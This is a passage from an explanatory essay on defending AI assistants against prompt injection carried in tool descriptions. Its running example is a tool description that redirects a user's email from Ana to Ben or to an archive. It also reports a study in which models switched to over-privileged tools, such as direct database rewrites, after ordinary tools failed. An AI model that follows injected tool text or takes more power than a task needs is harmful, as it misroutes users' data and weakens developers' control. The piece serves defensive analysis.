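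OpenAI's own analogy also shows the limits of permissions. A company can let its support staff give refunds but cap the amount, because some customers will lie. The cap limits the company's losses, but the employee still has to judge which customers deserve a refund. In the email case, a host could restrict the mail tool to a list of approved colleagues. If Ana and Ben are both on the list and a tool description redirects an email meant for Ana to Ben, the restriction allows sending it to either of them, so the recipient depends on whose instruction the model follows.

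A host could go further and fix the recipient as soon as the user names one, before the model reads any tool text. This would work for Ana, but not if the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever manages the account, because a tool would then have to supply the name. The host can settle such cases by asking the user to confirm, but only if the user reads the request, and a host that asks about every email saves its user little effort.

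Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, studied how models choose among tools they are permitted to use. They gave eight models 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the tools had more power than the task needed, such as one that rewrote a company database directly instead of using the normal personnel form. The ordinary tools returned a temporary error the first time the model called them, which gave the model a reason to switch to a more powerful one.

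The researchers then added a note to each tool's description stating how much power the tool had. This reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while a note of the same length about response times didn't help. But on most models, the note alone mainly delayed the switch until the model had tried every ordinary tool. Combining the note with an instruction to use the least powerful tool worked better, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, the model failed to complete nearly half of the tasks the way the developer wanted, although it had permission to use every tool it chose.

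The experiment shows that a host can influence a model through tool descriptions, which attackers also use. It doesn't measure how these models treat a stranger's instructions, because no one was attacking them. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the notes would have to come from a trusted source, since a malicious server could describe its own tool as harmless.

Permissions and training also affect different measurements, so a study that changes both at once can't show which one worked. Suppose that, with no limits on the mail tool, a model sends an email meant for Ana to the archive in 30 of 100 trials and to Ana in the other 70. The host then blocks the archive address, but the model still tries to send the email there in 30 trials. The attack success rate falls from 30% to zero, but Ana gets her email in only 70 trials, as before.
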